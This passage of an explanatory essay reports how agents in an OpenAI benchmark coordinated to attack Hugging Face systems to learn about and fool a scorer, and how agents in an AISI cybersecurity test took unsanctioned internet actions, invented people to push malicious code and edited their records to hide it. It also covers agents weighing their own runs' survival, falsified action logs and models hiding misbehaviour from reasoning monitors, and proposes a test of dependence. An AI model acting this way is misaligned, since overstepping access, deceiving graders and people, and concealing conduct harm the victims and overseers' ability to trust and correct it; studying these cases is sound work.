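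OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must retrieve a piece of data from a test program by exploiting one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

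The agents had already worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to retrieve. But they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the data the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They hoped private data at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. METR used an AI model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and many gave several.

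| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
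| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain. However, the interest in scoring also appears throughout the agents' messages.

As far as METR can tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts. The agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had. Their mistake about how OpenAI would judge them therefore led them to attack a company for information they didn't need. An agent can competently plan a complicated attack and still be wrong about whether the attack serves its goal.

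The agents were pursuing an immediate task, but their joint project continued for days and outlasted many of them. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to many others. Most agents shared discoveries even when this did nothing for their own results, possibly because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations. No single agent needed a lasting goal for the project to continue.

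### What the agents were willing to risk

Many agents weighed consequences for themselves, but mostly in terms of passing the test. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Another abandoned a risky experiment because it thought the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own result.

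Both agents reasoned much like the expected-utility maximisers in earlier examples, but neither placed much value on survival apart from the task. Agents expected their runs to end when they submitted an answer, and many made an effort to help agents that would keep running. This resembles Bostrom's AI that accepts shutdown to help its successor, and it weakens the survival premise of the argument from dependence.

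The agents sometimes protected things they relied on. They asked one another to hold off on changing shared tools, and one agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before it replaced a missing shared file. Other agents were less careful, including one that gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a riskier step.

Earlier in July, agents had used an internal software service so heavily that it failed. The outage led to a security investigation, and OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there. As with the Newfoundland cod, many users together damaged something each of them found useful.

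### Why a few agents held back

Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted this but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

The clearest refusals cited ethics. One agent decided the activity was malicious and avoided it altogether. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). This restraint looks like an effect of trained values, though the values were too weak or too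 narrow to stop most agents from taking part.

At least one agent considered keeping a method from the other agents until it had finished using it, apparently because wider use might lead someone to close the gap. METR isn't certain what the agent meant, but this is close to instrumental restraint, because the agent wanted to preserve an opportunity for itself and showed no concern for the people who might be harmed.

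Agents also didn't alert people to the misconduct, although doing so would have limited the harm. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered it, and none went through with it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to contact anyone, though they didn't look for one. Giving agents an obvious way to report problems would help show how often they stay silent because they are unable to report.

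### 122 runs with internet access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed misconduct on a smaller scale later that month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated computer networks and ran it 122 times. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the conditions differed from public use. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

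| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rates are about 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these are rough guides because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and materials it had left online. The other models' clean records are also weak evidence of restraint, because those models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would have about a 13% chance of completing nine without incident.

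In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real harm.

AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the assigned task. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. But some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

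The agent that edited its activity evidently expected that people might stop it, so it seems to have weighed some consequences of discovery. Those consequences may have mattered to it only because they threatened the task. AISI also can't say how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. If it thought they were part of the simulation, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to real people, but developers still have to worry about agents mistaking real people for simulated ones.

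### Why behaviour rarely reveals the motive

No agent in AISI's runs tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems. This is consistent with instrumental restraint, since the agents ran on those systems. But the agents already had internet access, so they had little to gain by breaking out. They might also have lacked the ability, had a trained aversion to attacking their host, or suspected that AISI was watching for an escape.

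These explanations fit the same behaviour but make different predictions about when it would change.

| Why the agent holds back | What would probably end its restraint |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | It no longer needs the system or fears the consequences |
| Trained values | Retraining, or a situation in which it doesn't apply those values |
| Inability | Better skills, tools or access |
| Suspicion of a test | Confidence that the situation is real |

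An agent may also have more than one reason for restraint. If it both dislikes causing damage and fears punishment, it might hold back even if either reason were removed, so removing only one wouldn't reveal both.

OpenAI's agents tampered with the systems that ran them, and some crashed their own runs while experimenting. Depending on a system therefore doesn't reliably stop an agent from damaging it. However, many of these agents expected to fail their tasks anyway, so they had little to lose. An agent in the middle of valuable work might have been more careful.

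Written reasoning helps to distinguish agents' motives, but it may not accurately reflect what caused their behaviour. METR also found false records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, mostly small and obvious tests of ways to deceive the scorer. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though some of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made that agent's motives look better than they were.

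Training can make it harder to tell why an agent holds back. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In Lo and Zhao's own model of selection among AI systems, penalties favour real compliance only if they are strong enough to discourage misconduct but not so strong that faking compliance or evading control works better. An agent that always gives ethical reasons for holding back may therefore have learned either ethics or which reasons avoid a penalty.

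According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigators also look to training for the causes of misconduct, by asking whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour. If agents had earned rewards for finding unauthorised shortcuts in many unrelated tasks, habit would explain a new shortcut better than a fresh calculation of self-interest would. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack did not cover this question.

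### How to test the effect of dependence

If the argument from dependence is right, an agent should be less willing to disrupt a system that its own hosting depends on. The blackmail scenarios varied the threat to the AI but not this kind of dependence, and the two incidents were not controlled experiments.

A suitable test could run entirely in simulation. Suppose an agent schedules deliveries for a warehouse and could work faster by diverting electricity from a nearby data centre, which would then shut down. The prompt and the system's records would show that the agent runs in that data centre in half the trials and elsewhere in the other half. The harm to other people, the chance of discovery and the agent's instructions would have to be the same in both versions.

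The agent would also need work that continued long after the shutdown, since an agent that had already finished would have no practical reason to protect its host. Researchers would have to confirm that the agent understood where it was running. They could check this in separate runs, because asking during the test might reveal the test's purpose. They would also need to confirm that the agent could divert the electricity when allowed to, to rule out inability.

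Even then, an agent might spare its host only to keep the user's deliveries moving. To check this, researchers could run another version in which a copy of the agent in a different data centre immediately takes over the work. An agent that still protected its host would seem to value its own continued operation. If it became willing to shut the host down, it had probably held back earlier for the sake of the task. Researchers could also vary how realistic the simulation looked to estimate how much the suspicion of being tested affects an agent's behaviour, though an agent might suspect a test without mentioning it.

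Suppose the agent diverted the electricity in 40% of runs when it was hosted elsewhere, but in only 10% when the shutdown would also stop the agent. Dependence would then account for the difference of 30 percentage points, but not for the 60% of runs in which the agent held back even though the shutdown would not have stopped it. A hundred runs of each version would be enough to show a gap this large, but reliably detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take more than 400 runs of each.
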